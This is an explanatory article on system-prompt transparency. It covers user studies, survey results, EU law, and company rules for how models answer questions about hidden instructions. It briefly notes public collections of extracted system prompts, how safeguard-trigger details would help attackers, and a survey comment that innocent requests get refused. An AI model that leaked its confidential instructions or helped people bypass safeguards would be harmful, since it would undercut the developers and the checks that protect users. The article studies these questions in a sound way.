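Companies object that openness would help attackers and competitors. Neumann and colleagues accept that secrecy can have legitimate purposes, such as protecting proprietary methods and keeping people from learning how to bypass safety measures. Anthropic made a similar argument for the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

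However, online communities already extract system prompts from commercial products and publish them. One such collection had about 65,900 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2025. Most ordinary users have never heard of these collections, but a determined attacker can consult them. This weakens the security argument for hiding the whole prompt. Still, extracted copies may be incomplete or out of date, and some details may be worth protecting.

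A company can also disclose that something happened without explaining how. For example, Anthropic later chose to have Fable 5 visibly switch to an older model when a safeguard is triggered. Users learn that a different model wrote the answer and can stop blaming their wording. They don't learn which words triggered the safeguard, which is the information an attacker would find most useful. The drawback is that attackers can now see when they have triggered it.

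### When more detail unsettles people

Experiments with a system much simpler than an AI assistant show that people don't always welcome an accurate account of how it works. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), participants wrote at least 100 words about an emotional experience while a program called the E-meter rated how positive or negative their writing was. The E-meter gave each of 600 common words a positive or negative weight and combined the weights into an overall score.

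One version of the E-meter displayed only the overall score on a gauge. The other also colored each word by its effect on the score. Both used the same calculation, so any difference in how people judged them came from the display. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 41 people recruited online to one version or the other, then asked how accurate the E-meter was. They also measured the gap between each participant's own rating of the writing and the rating they thought the E-meter had given it.

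The paper's regression gives the expected accuracy rating for each size of gap. Neighboring answers on each scale are one point apart.

| Gap between the user's rating and the E-meter's | Expected accuracy rating, gauge only | Expected accuracy rating, colored words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| 1 point | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2 points | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 points | 1.8 | 3.5 |

The colored words made the program seem less accurate to people who agreed with its score and more accurate to people who disagreed. The effect reversed at a disagreement of about 1.3 points. Those who agreed noticed mistakes in individual words that the gauge would have hidden. One complained that the program had treated "thrilled" as positive in "I was not thrilled". Those who disagreed could at least see that the program was responding to their words.

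These estimates are imprecise because the study had 41 participants. It measured how accurate the program seemed to people, which is different from whether they understood it. The E-meter estimated emotion poorly, with an average error of about 16 points out of 100 when the researchers tested its model, so people who lowered their opinion after seeing its mistakes may have judged it more accurately.

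The participant whose words gave the paper its title had assumed that the program calculated a ratio of positive to negative words, but one strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. The colors made the participant doubt this theory, as a good explanation should, but the participant was left confused and didn't find the right one. Another participant did work out that "upset" had a particularly large effect.

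The interviews also give some evidence about whether people understood what caused the program's output. In a preliminary study with 12 students, only half of those who saw just the gauge formed an accurate idea of how the program worked. In the main experiment, one person with the gauge thought the program was responding to the length and speed of their typing, and another thought it was measuring words per minute. People who saw the colored words generally understood that it was rating individual words. But the colors could show nearly the whole calculation only because the program was so simple. A list of sources shows far less of how a language model produces a reply.

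### Showing detail in stages

People's preferences before using a system can also be a poor guide to what they will want later. In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people tried both versions of the E-meter. Beforehand, they expected the version with colored words to be slightly more accurate than the one with a gauge (average ratings of 4.57 and 4.24). Afterward, exactly half preferred each version.

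Thirteen people called the coloring distracting, though scores on a standard questionnaire showed no difference in mental workload. More worryingly, about a quarter of those who preferred the gauge chose it because they thought it was based on the whole text instead of single words, when both versions used the same calculation. The gauge hid the details, which led them to credit the program with an ability it didn't have.

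Springer and Whittaker propose showing the details in stages. The E-meter would at first display only the score and a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?" The first press would bring up a one-sentence explanation, the second would highlight the few most influential words, and further presses would reveal more about the model and its training data. One student in the interviews had already tried to press the button a second time and was disappointed to find nothing more, saying, "I want bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does."

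The same approach would suit a chat assistant. A reply could carry a short note, such as "Used your saved diet", which opens the list of sources and then offers a comparison with a reply written without them. This would avoid much of the overload and some of the privacy risk. But people who never open the note would keep whatever theory they started with, so its wording matters most. It should say "used" only if the product has some evidence that the saved diet affected the reply. Without that evidence, "Had access to your saved diet" would be more accurate, though less impressive.

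Springer and Whittaker didn't test the full sequence, and neither of their papers tested whether a list of sources helps people judge what caused a chatbot's reply. A direct test would show the list to a random subset of users, then ask all users whether the reply would have changed without a particular memory. Researchers could find the right answer by generating many replies with and without that memory. A useful list would help people identify the memories that mattered without making them credit those that didn't. If it made people more likely to credit both kinds, it would only be increasing their trust in the list.

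### What users want to know about system prompts

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people about system prompts, using real examples from Anthropic and xAI. Of these, 43 percent already knew that such instructions existed, 45 percent had suspected it, and only 12 percent had been fully unaware. But 44 percent used AI at least daily, so the general public is probably less aware.

Eighty-nine percent of participants favored some level of transparency. This includes 21 percent who said it depended on the situation, often wanting it for medical, legal or financial advice or when a request failed. One wrote that "Some innocent requests are sometimes ignored by the AI", which made them curious about what was limiting it. This is a good reason to want disclosure, since rewording a request won't help if it is forbidden.

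More than half of participants saw no reason to hide the system prompt from them personally, but over 90 percent accepted at least one argument against publishing it. Most people who wanted transparency therefore also saw some danger in it. Security risks convinced 73 percent, the potential for misuse 57 percent and political weaponization 40 percent. Participants cared less about companies' brands and legal liability.

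People disagreed about the form disclosure should take. The complete prompt was the most popular option, at 27 percent, followed by a summary at 23 percent. They most often chose the full text for the settings page and a summary for the start of a new chat, which fits the case for showing detail in stages. The most popular times for disclosure were at first use (60 percent), after a system update (55 percent) and on demand in the settings (55 percent). The interest in updates suggests that many people want to know what has changed, which lists of sources don't show.

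Most participants (79 percent) also wanted some influence over system prompts, but only 8 percent wanted to edit them without restrictions. More popular choices included setting preferences and picking from ready-made options. One participant didn't want to "act as a developer for the AI" because they couldn't predict how their changes would affect its output. That worry is sensible if users have no way to compare replies.

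The survey asked people to choose from mock-ups, but they didn't have to use what they chose. In the E-meter experiment, an early preference for detail disappeared with use, so the 89 percent figure is better evidence that people object to secrecy than that they would read 2,000 words of instructions.

### What European law requires

The European Union has some of the strictest rules on automated systems, but none of its main laws gives users a general right to learn why an assistant suggested a particular recipe.

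The GDPR comes closest to covering what information was available for a reply. Article 15, which participants in the study by Dash and colleagues relied on, gives people a right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. The company normally has a month to respond, so the right is useful for finding an old memory but not for understanding a reply someone has just received. The copy also doesn't show which items the product retrieved for a reply or whether they changed it.

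People have stronger rights over important automated decisions. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. Where the law allows such a decision on the basis of a contract or explicit consent, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

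In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. It suggested that a company could explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The court also ruled that a company can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

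Article 22 will rarely apply to ordinary chats, since a dinner suggestion isn't a decision with significant effects. It is much more likely to apply when a bank lets an assistant reject loan applications. Advice falls between the two. A user who accepts a low salary on an assistant's recommendation may lose thousands of dollars, but Article 22 probably wouldn't apply because the user made the decision.

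Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems, which select or rank what people see. The explanation must cover the most significant criteria, why they matter, and any options for changing the parameters. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling.

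These rules don't fit chatbots well. The act defines an online platform as a service that stores information from users and spreads it to the public, whereas an assistant generates a private reply for one person. A chatbot's search feature or public app store could fall under the act even if its ordinary conversations don't. Even where Article 27 applies, a general description of the main parameters would explain how recommendations usually work but not which memory affected a particular reply.

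The EU's AI Act deals with a more basic kind of disclosure. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization uses certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit, to make a decision that significantly harms them. That organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so an employer couldn't simply refer a rejected applicant to the company that built the model.

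Together, these laws require more explanation as the consequences become more serious. This priority is reasonable, but it leaves everyday personalization largely to the companies. Neumann and colleagues note that some governments also require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance purposes. Such disclosure may help officials without telling users anything.

### What companies tell their models about hidden instructions

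Companies also decide how an assistant should respond when users ask about hidden instructions. Neumann and colleagues cite Microsoft training material that tells developers to have the model "respectfully decline" such requests because its rules are "confidential and permanent".

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. Under the early 2025 version, the assistant should not reveal confidential system and developer messages when a user probes for them, and should neither confirm nor deny what they contain. This protects developers, but a user who gets such a refusal can't tell whether a hidden instruction caused the behavior they are asking about.

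Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also lets Claude decline to share a system prompt. But it requires Claude to be honest with users even if a business that builds on the model instructs it otherwise, which seems to rule out denying that a system prompt exists. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't explain why, so they can look for help elsewhere.

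That last rule would help with one of the most common problems. Suppose a cooking app's system prompt forbids wine recommendations, and a user has asked for one in three different ways. If the assistant says "I can't recommend wine in this app", the user learns that a fourth wording won't work either, and the assistant reveals almost nothing about the developer's prompt. Such rules are harder to apply when a hidden instruction changes only the tone or emphasis of a reply, because the assistant hasn't refused anything and the user has no reason to ask.
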